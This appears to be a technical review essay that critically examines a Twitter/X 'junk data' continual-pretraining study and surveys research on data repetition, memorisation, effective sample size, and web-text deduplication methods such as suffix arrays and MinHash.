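Under M1, the all-junk model scored 14.9 points below the control model on ARC-Challenge and 18.7 points below it on RULER. Under M2, the gaps were 8.9 and 7.6 points. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 2 points. The gaps of 14.9 and 8.9 points are therefore too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, but a gap of one or two points could be. The standard error doesn't cover how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated, and the paper's tables give only one score per condition.

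The drop in RULER scores varied by task. The M1 junk model still found a single planted item in at least 97% of cases. On variable tracking, where the model must list every variable that holds a given value, it scored 22.4, compared with 86.3 for the control model.

Some of the damage is to instruction-following. The Alpaca tuning cut the gap between a junk model and a control model on RULER from 51 points to 19. But it widened the gap on ARC-Challenge without chain of thought from 5.2 points to 7.1, so a failure to follow instructions doesn't explain all of the damage.

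Llama 3 8B was the most sensitive of the four models and Qwen3 4B the least. In Qwen3 4B, M1 junk lowered ARC-Challenge with chain of thought from 90.3 to 86.4 and RULER from 94.1 to 93.3, relative to control, while M2 junk lowered neither score by as much as a point. In the small Qwen2.5 0.5B, M1 junk lowered ARC-Challenge from 38.1 to 31.4 and RULER from 67.8 to 47.6, a larger RULER loss than Llama's, but M2 junk lowered them by only 0.3 and 3.1 points. So the M2 effect, which rests on a judgement of quality, almost disappeared in these two models.

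Xing and colleagues summarise the results across all four models with Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between the junk and control averages by the spread between models. They report values above 0.3 for reasoning and long-context tasks, which is conventionally a small effect. The statistic is hard to interpret here because the control models range from 38 to 90 on ARC-Challenge, so even a large drop in every model would look small next to that spread.

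The researchers also trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on M1 junk. Its score on ARC-Challenge without chain of thought fell 5 points from the baseline, compared with 5.9 for the 8B model. The results for the larger model include no control run, so further training on any raw text might have caused the loss.

### Vocabulary, duplicates and the number of posts

For the M1 corpora, the type-token ratio was 0.0353 for junk and 0.0326 for control. Both M2 corpora had a ratio of 0.0364, and no mixture in either series went above 0.0375. These ratios can be compared directly because the corpora have the same number of tokens. The M1 junk contained about 43,000 distinct tokens and the control about 40,000.

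Xing and colleagues conclude that neither a poor vocabulary nor excessive repetition drives the decline. The ratio supports the claim about vocabulary, but it is weak evidence against repetition because it counts only single tokens. They then suggest that incoherent meaning, unreliable facts or poor reasoning in the posts are more likely causes. A similar vocabulary doesn't show this, and the suggestion is especially doubtful for M1, because they selected those posts by length and popularity without looking at the content.

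The duplicate counts measure repetition more directly. Exact duplicates made up 5.1% of the M1 junk and 14.1% of the M1 control. Automated posting could explain this, since a program that repeatedly posts the same long advertisement produces text that nobody likes. In M2, the junk had more duplicates than the control (2.6% against 0.5%), as the diversity account predicts, but the amounts are tiny. The M1 control had more than five times the duplicate rate of the M2 junk, yet the model trained on it scored higher on both ARC-Challenge (72.1 against 67.7) and RULER (89.7 against 86.2).

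The number of posts points the same way. The researchers matched tokens, and the M1 junk posts are much shorter than the control posts, so 1.22 million tokens make

$$\frac{1{,}220{,}000}{30}\approx 40{,}700 \text{ junk posts at least,}\qquad \frac{1{,}220{,}000}{100}=12{,}200 \text{ control posts at most.}$$

If the duplicate percentages count surplus copies, removing them leaves at least 38,600 different junk posts and at most 10,500 different control posts. The junk corpus therefore held more than three and a half times as many distinct documents as the control. The number of documents is a crude measure of diversity, but if low diversity caused the M1 result, it must lie in something other than vocabulary, copying or the number of separate texts.

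The paper describes a pool of one million posts, about 3% of which have a popularity above 500. Even if each of those roughly 30,000 posts had 29 tokens, they would supply only 870,000 tokens, well short of the junk corpus's 1.22 million. Either the pool was larger or the junk corpus repeats posts. A larger pool is more likely, because the rate of exact duplicates is only 5.1% and the dataset the paper links to has "100m" in its name.

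Training for three epochs adds another kind of repetition, since the model processes every post three times. The researchers checked its effect by stopping training earlier. On RULER, the M1 junk model was already 19.4 points behind the control after one epoch, and it was 18.7 behind after three. On ARC-Challenge without chain of thought, the gap was 3.3 points after one epoch and 4.6 after three. The researchers take the early decline as evidence against overfitting and catastrophic forgetting. It is good evidence against overfitting to repeated posts, but it doesn't rule out forgetting, because a model can lose old abilities in a single pass over unfamiliar text.

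### Short posts, popular posts and ordinary text

To separate the two ingredients of M1, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on corpora selected by length alone and by popularity alone. They added two further controls with the same token budget. One was a random sample of tweets, and the other came from C4, a large public corpus of filtered web pages. Sorted by ARC-Challenge with chain of thought, the results are:

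| Training text | ARC-Challenge | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long posts, any popularity | 75.2 | 90.1 |
| Long posts, zero popularity (M1 control) | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Posts of any length, zero popularity | 70.7 | 83.9 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Short posts, any popularity | 65.2 | 73.2 |
| Short posts, popularity over 500 (M1 junk) | 57.2 | 71.0 |
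| Posts of any length, popularity over 500 | 54.1 | 70.2 |

In the abstract, Xing and colleagues call popularity a better indicator of brain rot than length. The table supports this for ARC-Challenge, where selecting by popularity produced a gap of 16.6 points and selecting by length produced a gap of 10.0. On RULER, selecting by length produced the larger gap, 16.9 points compared with 13.7 for popularity.

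In this table, RULER scores stay near 90 in every run that used long posts or web pages. Random tweets, half of which are under 30 tokens, lowered the score to 76.4, a drop that covers 13.3 of the 18.7 points between the M1 control and M1 junk. A random sample has roughly the same range of topics and authors as the collection it comes from, so most of the RULER gap appears without any narrowing of topics. The M1 control was the unusual corpus, since it consisted of the longest 1% of posts.

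Short posts could plausibly do this harm without being bad or repetitive, though the mechanism depends on how the training software arranged them. If it joined posts end to end into blocks of 2,048 tokens, a block of M1 junk would contain at least about 70 unrelated posts, and a block of control text at most about 20. Text more than 30 tokens back in a junk block would almost never help to predict the next token, so training would teach the model to ignore the distant text that RULER tests. If the software instead treated every post as a separate example, with eight examples per weight update, three epochs would take more than 15,000 updates on junk and fewer than 4,600 on control text. The amounts of training would then be very unequal despite the equal token budgets.

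Length can't fully explain the decline, though. Training on popular posts of any length lowered the RULER score to 70.2, and in the conference submission Xing and colleagues found almost no correlation between popularity and length (0.076), so the popular posts apparently weren't just the short ones.

The ARC-Challenge column is harder to explain. C4 and random tweets gave nearly the same score, 66.6 and 66.8, even though C4 is filtered web prose. Both are about 10 points below the baseline, and the M1 junk is 20 points below it, so about half of the total loss also occurs with text that isn't junk. That half probably comes from continual pretraining itself, which pulls an instruction-tuned model back towards plain text and away from writing out its reasoning. It is unclear why the M1 control's long tweets did so much less damage than C4, though variation between training runs may be part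 of the answer. The size of the junk effect therefore depends on the comparison. It is 14.9 points against the M1 control, 9.4 against C4 and 9.6 against random tweets.

A change in the training settings had a similar lesson. With a learning rate ten times smaller, so that each update changed the weights less, the RULER gap between M1 junk and control shrank from 18.7 to 4.3 points. The gap on ARC-Challenge without chain of thought hardly moved, from 4.6 to 4.1. The long-context loss is thus something that a given text does at a given training strength, and a developer could avoid much of it without touching the corpus. (The smaller rate has a cost, because the model also learns less of the new text.)

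The remaining drop of 9 or 10 points on ARC-Challenge, beyond what ordinary text causes, seems to be linked to popularity. The model trained on short posts in general scored 65.2, close to the one trained on random tweets, while the model trained on short popular posts (M1 junk) scored 57.2. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to sort these two models' wrong answers by type of failure, and the main difference was that the M1 junk model more often answered without reasoning. It did so in about 375 of its 501 wrong answers, compared with about 120 of 402 for the model trained on short posts in general.

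The models presumably never saw the like counts, so popularity can affect them only through the text of the posts. Popular posts may be mostly punchlines, slogans and reactions, which give no examples of reasoning and would count as low quality by most standards. They may also come mostly from a small number of celebrities, brands and meme accounts, in which case the corpus could have few duplicates and a rich vocabulary and still cover a narrow range of voices and subjects. The researchers note that a poorly written post can become popular because an influential account posted it.

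The published checks can't tell these apart. The paper doesn't report compression ratios for words or parts of speech, which would show whether the popular posts follow a few templates. It also doesn't measure semantic diversity, for example with a Vendi score, or count topics or posts per author. Without those measurements, low diversity remains a possible cause of the popularity effect, but there is no direct evidence for it.

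The researchers also tried to repair the model after M1 junk training. They trained it further on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 and, separately, on up to 1.2 million tokens of M1 control posts, but both helped less than more instruction tuning. Even the best repair, which used all of the roughly 50,000 Alpaca examples, left the model 17.3 points below the baseline on ARC-Challenge with chain of thought and 9 points below it on RULER. They conclude that the model has internalized the damage. If the model merely lacked variety, one might expect varied text to restore it. However, C4's failure to do so is weak evidence against that explanation, because training on the same kind of text lowered a healthy model's ARC-Challenge score from 77.2 to 66.6.

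### What the quality label contains

M2 looks like the cleaner test of quality because GPT-4o-mini judges each post, but its prompt also selects for style and subject. The prompt lists six signs of junk. Three concern truth or exaggeration: conspiracy theories and unsupported claims, clickbait, and misinformation. The others are extreme brevity, spam-like repetition or promotion, and superficial lifestyle posts about things like exotic vacations and perfect relationships. Junk posts selected this way will be shorter, more formulaic and differently distributed over subjects than the control posts, even if they are no less accurate.

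In the conference submission, the label had a correlation of 0.463 with the logarithm of a post's length and 0.065 with its popularity. The current version gives 0.36 as the upper limit for both correlations. A loss under M2 therefore can't be attributed to bad content alone.

For Llama 3 8B, replacing a fifth of the M2 junk with control text raised the ARC-Challenge score from 67.7 to 77.6, slightly above the pure control, and closed 88% of the gap between junk and control on RULER. If harm depended only on the average quality of the corpus, this replacement should have closed about a fifth of the gap, for an ARC-Challenge score of about 69.5. Under M1, the same replacement closed less than half of the gap on either test.

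Differences in diversity could explain the M2 jump. The first 244,000 tokens of control text would add subjects and sentence patterns that the junk lacks, and further control text would mostly repeat them. If so, a mixture should also beat both pure corpora, because it has the widest range of subjects and patterns. Three mixtures did beat the control on ARC-Challenge, but by a point or less, which is well within the error, and none beat it on RULER.

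Text quality could also explain the jump, if the effect doesn't depend on average quality. Perhaps a model needs only a modest amount of explanatory text to keep producing explanations, and produces fewer when it gets less than that. In that case, the 20% helps because the text is good, and a different 20% that was just as different from the junk but badly reasoned would not help. The results from the mixtures can't show which account is right, because the added text was both better than the junk and different from it.

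Four of the five M2 conditions gave nearly the same scores, while pure junk scored far lower. This pattern could reflect a threshold, but it could also come from one unlucky training run. In the two Qwen models above, replacing a fifth of the junk with control text changed the scores by no more than about a point on either test, because pure junk had lowered them only slightly.

The random tweets give another reason for caution. GPT-4o-mini sorted posts into just two classes, so a random sample of tweets should be a mixture of M2 junk and M2 control. A model trained on that sample should therefore score between 86.2 and 93.8 on RULER, the scores for the two M2 corpora. It scored 76.4, about 10 points below the model trained on pure M2 junk. Either the researchers prepared the M2 corpora differently from the random sample, or scores can vary between runs by more than the 7.6-point M2 effect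 on RULER. Running each condition several times would show which explanation is right.

### From "causal driver" to "pilot study"

The paper's causal claim has changed since it first appeared in October 2025. On their project page, which follows the first version, Xing and colleagues set out to "causally isolate data quality" and conclude that "data quality is a causal driver of LLM capability decay". Fortune (2025) repeated the claim of lasting cognitive decline and noted that the study was a preprint. The conference submission has the same causal wording and a heading stating that the junk "effectively results in cognitive decline".

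In the current version, Xing and colleagues have added *A Pilot Study on Twitter/X* to the title and changed the heading to say that junk and decline "are associated". They earlier said that they validated the hypothesis, but now say that they provide initial evidence for it, and they limit the findings to Twitter/X and the models they studied. They also no longer name data quality as the cause, writing instead that "social effects of data could be a causal driver" of the decline. Some of the earlier, more confident wording remains. The abstract still states the hypothesis that junk "induces lasting cognitive decline", and an appendix describes the goal as a causal proof of concept.

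The M1 control also changed, from posts with a popularity of up to 500 to posts with none. The junk scores stayed the same, but the control's ARC-Challenge score with chain of thought fell from 74.9 to 72.1, which narrowed the gap from 17.7 to 14.9 points. If popularity did harm at every level, removing the mildly popular posts should have raised the control's score. The drop is too small to be strong evidence, but together with the score of 75.2 for long posts of any popularity, it suggests that any harm associated with popularity is absent in long posts or appears only when highly popular posts dominate the corpus.

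The softer wording is only partly justified. The researchers chose which text each copy of a model received and kept the token budget and training recipe the same. So, run-to-run variation aside, they can say that M1 junk *caused* lower scores than the M1 control, and "associated" is weaker than it needs to be. The weak step is attributing the effect of a whole corpus to one of its properties, and "social effects" repeats that step with a different property. Likes and retweets can affect a model only through the posts that attracted them, and the experiment doesn't identify what in those posts does the harm.

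## Experiments that repeat data on purpose

Two sets of tweets always differ in more than one way. Researchers can avoid this problem by training on fewer documents from a single corpus and showing each one more often. If they pick the repeated documents at random, the text's average quality, style and mix of subjects stay the same, apart from chance variation. Only the number of distinct documents falls, so if the model gets worse, low diversity is the cause.

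These experiments mostly test duplication, which is one kind of low diversity. Training a model on one page a hundred times is different from training it on a hundred different posts about the same celebrity.

### Repeating a small subset or the whole corpus

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90% of those tokens came from text used once, and 10% from a small random subset repeated many times. They measured loss on held-out text with none of the repeated documents. With 0.1% of the data repeated 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model did only about as well as a model half its size.

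In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) repeated the whole corpus instead and found much less harm. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens. Repeating data for up to about four epochs made no significant difference to a smaller model's scores on 19 language tasks, but the scores began to drop after that.

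They summarised their runs with a formula for *effective data*, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text. If $U$ is the number of distinct tokens and $R$ the number of passes after the first,

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\big(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\big), \qquad R^{*}\approx 15.$$

Training for four epochs ($R=3$) is equivalent to training on about $3.7U$ of fresh text, which is 93% of $4U$. Sixteen epochs are equivalent to about $10.5U$, and no number of epochs is equivalent to more than about $16U$.

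These results are consistent because the two groups repeated individual documents a very different number of times. In the experiment by Hernandez and colleagues, about 90% of the training stream was distinct text, but the repeated documents appeared 100 times each. In the four-epoch run, only 25% of the stream was distinct, but no document appeared more than four times. The first stream did more harm despite having far more distinct text. Hernandez and colleagues also found that repeating a subset a few times did little damage, and the other group found that some models that repeated a whole corpus for 44 epochs got worse midway through training.

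Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, kept the number of distinct tokens and the total number of tokens the same, and found that concentrating the repeats on fewer samples raised the loss. A duplicate rate is therefore not enough to judge a corpus. A 14% duplicate rate, like that of the Twitter/X control corpus, could come from many posts appearing twice or from one advertisement appearing more than a thousand times, and the second case could be much more harmful.

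### Wasted tokens and active damage

Repeating data can make a model worse. Chai and Xiong compared repeated runs with a single pass over the same distinct text, and in about a quarter of the comparisons the repeated run ended with a higher loss. The formula for effective data cannot capture this harm, because in it more passes never lower $D'$. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) accounts for it by adding an overfitting penalty to the usual formula for loss. The penalty grows faster than linearly with the number of repetitions, and it is steeper for larger models and smaller pools of distinct text.

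A model that trains on a useless corpus should end up roughly where it began, but the models trained on junk text in the Twitter/X experiment lost abilities they already had. Low diversity can explain that loss only if it damages a model rather than just wasting training.

Repeating data a few times seldom degrades a model. Across the grid of models that Chai and Xiong trained, a token in its second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in models trained on 300 tokens per parameter.

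### How memorisation could cause the damage

Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage comes from memorisation, and they give some rough arithmetic for it. An 800-million-parameter model typically has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and a 400-million-parameter model about 2.2. Text that a model has fully memorised has a loss near zero. Suppose the larger model spends half its capacity on memorising the repeated 10% of the stream, and so predicts the other 90% like a model half its size. Its average training loss is then

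$$0.9\times 2.2 + 0.1\times 0 = 1.98,$$

slightly below the 2.0 it would have without memorising. Training lowers the average loss, so it can favour this trade even though the model gets worse at all new text.

Repeated text does the most harm when the pool is small enough to memorise but large enough that memorising it uses up much of the model's capacity. The model can't memorise a large pool in which each document appears only a few times, and memorising a tiny pool takes so little capacity that the rest of the model's performance hardly suffers. In the experiment, the harm peaked at intermediate repeat counts, at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

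Repetition also harmed copying more than general performance. To test copying, the researchers gave the models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel eleven times in a row, so that a model could predict the later copies by looking back. When 3% of the training tokens were repeated at the most harmful rate, models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size, while their general loss was no worse than that of a model about 15% smaller. *Induction heads*, the parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it, also worked less well. One very simple model, trained with 10% repeated data, assigned a probability of under 4% to completing "Pot" as "Potters" in the last three places where the name occurs, compared with over 97% for the control.

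RULER also requires a model to find and use earlier text, so harmful repetition would be expected to lower RULER scores. But exact copies can't explain the drop in scores in the Twitter/X experiment, because the control data had more of them than the junk data.

Later training can also reduce the harm. In the most extreme case, where 90% of the pretraining tokens were repeats, the model performed like one 73 times smaller. After fine-tuning on unique Python code, it performed like a model 1.6 times smaller than one trained on the code from scratch.

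### Finding the worst repeat count

Every model in the 2022 experiment trained on 100 billion tokens, which was far more than is efficient for the small models and too few for the large ones. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with token budgets that grow with model size. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on already deduplicated educational web pages.

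Their standard budget is 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with $N$ parameters trains on $T=20N$ tokens. Training takes about $6NT$ arithmetic operations, which comes to $120N^2$. They also ran budgets from a quarter of this amount to four times as much, although the largest model trained only on the standard one. In every run, 10% of the tokens came from a repeated pool. If each document in the pool appears $R$ times, the pool holds

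$$D_r=\frac{0.1\,T}{R}$$

distinct tokens. For the 344-million-parameter model, $T$ is 6.9 billion and the repeated share is 690 million tokens. These could be 69 million distinct tokens seen ten times each, or 690,000 seen a thousand times each. Both runs use the same amount of computation and the same amount of repeated text. The researchers shuffled the copies in among the other documents and measured the final loss on about 150 million held-out tokens.

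For every model size and training budget, the loss was highest at an intermediate repeat count. At the worst count, it was between 1.0% and 4.2% above the loss without repetition, with a median of 3.1%. The loss peaked at about 1,400 repeats for the smallest model and about 155 for the largest. At those peaks, the repeated pool held about 50,000 tokens of distinct text for the smallest model and 4.5 million for the largest. This fits the memorisation account, since a larger model can memorise a larger pool. Training length had little effect on where the peak fell.

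A rise of 3% sounds small, so the researchers converted it into wasted computation. They fitted a curve to the six runs without repetition at the standard budget,

$$L(C)=2.365+6.647\times 10^{5}\,C^{-0.317},$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation. For a run with repeated data, they read off the amount $C^{*}$ at which a model without repetition would have reached the same loss. The *compute-equivalent loss* is the share of computation that was in effect thrown away:

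$$\text{CEL}=1-\frac{C^{*}}{C}.$$

At the worst repeat count, repeating a tenth of the text cancelled the benefit of 19% of the training computation for the smallest model and 33% for the largest. Even a third of the computation corresponds to a small change in loss, because the curve of loss against computation is shallow. For the largest model, the curve gives a loss of about 2.93 nats at full computation and about 3.01 at two-thirds of it.

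These figures are less certain than the shape of the curves. The researchers trained each combination of size, budget and repeat count only once, and fitted three constants to six runs. They treat the values of CEL as point estimates and the peak itself as the solid finding. The smallest model's worst pool held only about 50,000 tokens, so its text could have been unusually good or bad by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the peak, because the trend is regular across 25 combinations of size and budget.

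They also warn against extending the trend too far. Their fit for the worst repeat count is $R^{\text{peak}}=2.31\times10^{10}N^{-0.96}$, which falls to 1 at about 60 billion parameters. A repeat count of 1 means that nothing repeats, so the formula no longer makes sense at that size. For very large models, they take the trend only as a sign that the capacity to memorise grows quickly with scale. Their abstract slightly overstates the result by saying that the most damaging amount of repeated data grows faster than compute. In their fit, that amount grows as $C^{0.93}$, which is faster than the token budget but a little slower than compute.

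### The same peak in linear regression

To test whether the peak was peculiar to transformers, Chudnovsky and colleagues looked for it in linear regression, where they could calculate the error exactly. In their model, the answer $y$ depends on $p$ features of each example, but the learner is given only $m$ of them. The hidden features act like noise, which tends to cancel out across independent examples but can't across copies of the same example, because they all have the same hidden features.

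Let $C_u$ and $C_d$ be the matrices $X^{\top}X$ of visible features for the unique and the repeated examples. If each repeated example appears $r$ times, the expected test error is

$$\|\beta_{\text{out}}\|^2\Big[1+\operatorname{tr}\big(B^{-1}(C_u+r^2C_d)B^{-1}\big)\Big],\qquad B=C_u+rC_d,$$

where $\|\beta_{\text{out}}\|^2$ is the variance that the hidden features contribute. The important term is $r^2$. If the learner saw $r$ new examples in place of $r$ copies, the noise would grow only in proportion to $r$.

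The formula is easiest to follow in the extreme case where the copies outweigh a large number of unique examples. Let $d$ be the number of distinct repeated examples. If $d$ is well below $m$, the learner fits all of them exactly, including their noise, and the extra error is about $d/(m-d)$ times $\|\beta_{\text{out}}\|^2$. If $d$ is well above $m$, the learner can't fit them all, so their noise partly averages out and the multiplier is about $m/(d-m)$. With $m=100$, the multiplier is about 0.11 for 10 repeated examples, 1 for 50, and 0.11 again for 1,000. The extra error is largest when $d$ is close to $m$, where the learner has just enough capacity to fit all the noise.

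In simulations, the worst value of $d$ also grew with $m$, much as the size of the worst text pool grew with the size of the language model. So the statistics of copied samples alone can produce a peak. The researchers present this as a toy model to help explain the effect, and it leaves out most of what happens inside a language model.

### Different words, same meaning

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that it depends on the model whether documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act as duplicates. They made six altered versions of each of 1,000 web documents. Three were translations into Chinese, French and German, and the others had garbled characters, missing words or changed capitalisation.

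For each document and its translation, the researchers computed the *gradient*, the direction in which training on that text would push the model's weights. In weak models, the two gradients were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English documents. The stronger the model, the more similar the two gradients were. So a strong model learns much the same thing from the translation as from the original, and the translation works more like a second copy.

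Larger corpora also contain more documents of this kind. The researchers embedded about 190 million web documents and measured how close each one was to its nearest neighbour in samples of increasing size. Nearest neighbours got closer at a predictable rate as samples grew to about a million documents, and much faster than that rate beyond ten million.

They derived an *effective sample size* to measure how redundancy affects the training signal. It is the number of independent documents that would carry as much signal as the redundant set. Suppose a corpus expresses $K$ equally common meanings and the model trains on $n$ documents drawn from it. Let $\sigma^2$ be the average squared distance between a document's gradient and the average gradient. Let $\rho$ be the similarity between the gradients of two documents with the same meaning, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and assume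 that documents with different meanings have unrelated gradients.

The average of $n$ such gradients has an expected squared length of

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[\,n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\cdot\rho\sigma^2\Big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big[1+\frac{\rho(n-1)}{K}\Big].$$

The first term in the left-hand bracket comes from each document paired with itself. The other comes from the $n(n-1)$ pairs of different documents, which share a meaning with probability $1/K$. For $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent documents, the result would be $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

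$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\rho(n-1)/K}.$$

With a million documents and 100,000 meanings, a model with $\rho=0.2$ gets $1{,}000{,}000/3$, or about 333,000 effective documents. A stronger model with $\rho=0.8$ gets $1{,}000{,}000/9$, or about 111,000, from exactly the same corpus. (The two values of $\rho$ are illustrations, not measurements.) Adding documents without adding meanings soon stops helping, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $K/\rho$:

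| Documents, with 100,000 meanings | Effective number at ρ = 0.2 | Effective number at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 83,000 | 56,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 333,000 | 111,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 476,000 | 123,000 |
| No limit | 500,000 | 125,000 |

A diversity score computed from the text alone therefore can't fully describe how varied a corpus is for a particular model.

The formula measures how redundant the training signal is, not how much harm the redundancy does. When 10% of the stream consists of documents seen $r$ times each, the same reasoning gives an effective sample size of $n/(0.9+0.1r)$, because exact copies have $\rho=1$. The effective sample size keeps falling as $r$ grows, so if harm followed it, the highest repeat counts would be the worst. In the language models, however, the harm peaked and then partly receded as $r$ grew.

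Kazdan and colleagues also trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn with replacement from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small pools hurt the small models only slightly, but the harm grew quickly with model size. A developer who tested a pool on a small model could therefore badly underestimate how much it would harm a large one.

The larger models also trained on more tokens, so they went through each pool more often, and this result doesn't show that large models suffer more from the *same* repetition. If a document averages 1,000 tokens, the smallest model went through the 100,000-document pool about seven times and the largest about seventy times. Chai and Xiong found that larger models should take fewer epochs when the amount of distinct text is fixed, but that the best number hardly changes when distinct text grows with the model. The training runs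 behind this result also used exact copies as a worst-case substitute for documents with the same meaning, because models of this size don't yet recognise shared meaning. The claim that paraphrases and translations do real damage to strong models is based on the similarity of their gradients, and no training run has yet tested it directly.

### When repetition helps

Repetition can help in fine-tuning. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on long worked solutions, with the same number of weight updates in each comparison. Models trained on 400 solutions for 128 epochs scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on tests of competition mathematics and graduate-level science than models trained once on 51,200 solutions. The repetition didn't cause extra forgetting of general knowledge.

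Part of the gain came from the model finishing more of its attempts, since an unfinished attempt can't score. After one epoch, 24% of attempts ended before the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. The researchers suggest that repetition may draw out abilities the model already has, though they regard the cause as an open problem. Too much repetition reduced the gain for the smallest model they tested, Qwen3 4B, whose average score rose from 8% after one epoch to 29% after eight, then fell to 12% after 128.

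The experiments also varied the quality of the solutions. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, and repetition helped in both cases. Solutions from a much weaker teacher model gave lower scores, but repetition still helped. These gains from repetition are the opposite of what the diversity account would predict.

The advantage may hide a weakness that appears later. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained three copies of a 9-billion-parameter model on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. The first copy was trained on 579 solutions, each repeated about eight times. The second was trained on 4,480 solutions, each used once. The third was trained on the same 579 problems as the first, also about eight times each, but with a newly written solution each time. All three then solved about 95% of the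 test problems.

After one more epoch of training on unrelated everyday instructions, the copy that had seen repeated solutions fell to 86%, while the other two stayed at about 95%. Having few problems did no harm, so the weakness came from seeing the same texts again. Sheikh had trained an adapter, which is a small add-on to the model. The drop appeared when the later training continued the same adapter, and merging that adapter into the model and starting a new one prevented it. Five updates of reasoning training brought back nearly all of the ability, so it had not been erased. Under a harsher version of the later training, the size of the effect varied almost fivefold between runs, but its direction did not change.

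This experiment separates the effect of repeated text from that of a narrow range of subjects, which a count of distinct documents does not distinguish. The third copy of the model was trained on a narrow set of problems with no repeated text, and it did not degrade. If the same holds for junk text, a corpus that covers only a few subjects may be much safer than one that repeats the same sentences.

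### How far this carries over to junk text

Repetition experiments show that low diversity can harm a language model even when the quality of the text stays the same. But most of them measure loss in models trained from scratch, many of them small, and none of the experiments above tests safety. The claims about junk text concern reasoning and safety in finished models after continual pretraining.

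The closest match is *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), which covers continual pretraining on a limited set of mathematical text. Accuracy on mathematics rose with repetition until about 50 epochs, then fell sharply. So repeating useful text can damage reasoning in this setting, but only after far more passes than the three in the Twitter/X experiment. Fine-tuning runs in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) similarly went through 64 repetitions before overfitting.

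Both the junk and the control models were trained for those three passes, but the repetition could still have hurt one more than the other. Chai and Xiong found that more predictable text loses value faster when repeated, so three passes might do more harm with formulaic posts than with varied ones. But most of the gap between the junk and control models was already there after one pass.

The junk corpus could still be less diverse than the control if many of its posts said the same thing in different words, even though it had at least 38,600 different posts and the control had at most 10,500. Suppose the junk posts expressed only 2,000 distinct messages, and the model's gradients for two posts with the same message had a similarity of 0.5. The formula for effective sample size would then give the junk about 3,600 effective posts, fewer than the control would have if all its posts were unrelated.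 But a low effective sample size would only explain why the junk taught the model little. Something else, such as memorisation, would have to explain why the model lost abilities it already had.

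## Deduplication and quality filtering of real web text

Repetition experiments copy documents at random, but on the web, copying is linked to quality. A shop may generate thousands of nearly identical adverts from one template, and hundreds of sites may reprint one good news report. Developers who build a training corpus from web pages usually remove copies and filter out bad pages. Because of the link, removing copies also changes the average quality of the remaining text, and filtering for quality also changes how varied it is.

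### How developers find copies

The simplest method computes a short code, or hash, for each document and deletes any document whose code has already occurred. It misses copies that differ by even a single character. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) looks for repeated passages instead. The researchers joined all the documents into one long sequence and sorted its suffixes alphabetically. A suffix is the text from some position to the end. For "banana", the sorted suffixes are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. The two copies of "ana" are at the start of neighbouring entries, "ana" and "anana", so one pass down the list finds every repeated passage. When two documents shared a passage of at least 50 tokens, the researchers cut it from one of them.

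Removing repeated 50-token passages strips boilerplate from pages that otherwise differ, but it misses duplicate documents shorter than 50 tokens. The junk posts in the engagement version of the Twitter/X experiment were all under 30 tokens, so this method would miss any copies among them.

*MinHash* finds documents that are nearly the same. It treats each document as a set of n-grams, usually runs of five words, and estimates the share $s$ of the two documents' combined n-grams that occur in both. To do this, it applies a hash function that gives every n-gram an effectively random number, and keeps the smallest number for each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability $s$. Repeating this with many hash functions gives a reliable estimate without comparing the texts directly. With 112 functions in 14 groups of eight, a common setting, two documents count as duplicates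 if they agree on all eight numbers in at least one group. The probability of that is

$$P(s)=1-(1-s^8)^{14},$$

which is 5% at $s=0.5$, 77% at $s=0.75$ and 98.8% at $s=0.85$.

Changing one word in the middle of a 500-word page alters five of its 496 n-grams, so $s$ is 491/501, or 0.98, and MinHash will almost certainly find the copy. The same change to a 25-word tweet leaves 16 shared n-grams out of 26, so $s$ is 0.62 and the chance of a match is only about 25%. MinHash works best on longer templated pages. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) gives the examples of filler text written for search engines and licences that differ only in a few names. Related methods can also remove too much. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports that SimHash, another near-duplicate method, wrongly matched long documents to each other.

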